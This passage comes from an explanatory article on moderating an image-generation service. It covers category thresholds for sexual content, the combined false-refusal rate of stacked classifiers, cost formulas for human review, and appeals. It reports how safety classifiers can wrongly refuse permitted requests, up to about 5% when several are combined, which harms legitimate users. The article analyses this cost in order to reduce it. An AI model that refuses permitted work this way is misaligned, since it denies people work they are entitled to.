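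The host can divide sexual requests further by giving them different thresholds. The threshold should be lowest when the person shown might be a child, which is why the age margin on erotic pictures is wide. It should also be low when the user uploads a photograph of a real person, because the picture could wrong that person. It can be much higher when the only doubt is whether a plainly adult, imaginary figure is nude or lightly dressed.

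Even carefully set classifiers can together block too many permitted requests. If a host runs ten classifiers and each wrongly blocks 0.5% of permitted requests, together they could block almost 5%. The host therefore has to measure the false-refusal rate of the whole system as well as of each classifier.

### Review and appeal

Some requests are too doubtful to allow and too likely to be innocent to refuse without a second look. Let R be the cost of having a person review one, including staff time, delay and the loss of privacy. If reviewers always decide correctly, review is better than allowing the request when pM is greater than R, and better than refusing it when (1 − p)F is greater than R. So the host should send a request to a reviewer when p lies between:

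R / M and 1 − R / F

If M is 1,000F and a review costs half as much as a false refusal, this band runs from 0.05% to 50%. If a review costs more than a false refusal, the band disappears, and the host should allow or refuse without review.

Reviewing every request that falls between the looser and stricter thresholds can be impractical. In the example, there are about 250,000 of these a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 260 people working eight-hour days, who would find 40 violations. Reviewers would also see many private pictures, and reviewing suspected abuse can cause psychological harm.

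The host can reduce the work by reviewing the highest scores first. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends a Google tool that prioritises pictures for review by how likely they are to show abuse. High scores can be quite reliable. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an early tester of OpenAI's CSAM classifier, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. The other 28% were unconfirmed, which is far too many for automatic reports to the police. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations can get the classifier only if they have a way to review what it flags and to report abuse.

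For ordinary refusals, an appeal is usually better than automatic review. Most people whose beach picture is refused will change a few words or give up, and lose little. People tend to appeal when the refusal matters to them, as it might to a novelist with a deadline, so staff spend their time where F is high. Some people will appeal in bad faith, but the host can limit the number of appeals and check the account's history.

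The reason for a refusal determines what an appeal can achieve. If the classifier mislabeled a medical diagram as pornography, a reviewer can correct the error. If the doubt is about consent, the user may be able to supply evidence that the person agreed. If the doubt is about an imagined figure's age, the reviewer can only look at the picture again or offer an older-looking figure.

A high success rate for appeals doesn't show that the threshold is too strict. At a threshold of 0.1%, most refusals near the cut-off will be mistakes even if the threshold is right. For the same reason, the refusal message shouldn't accuse the user of anything.
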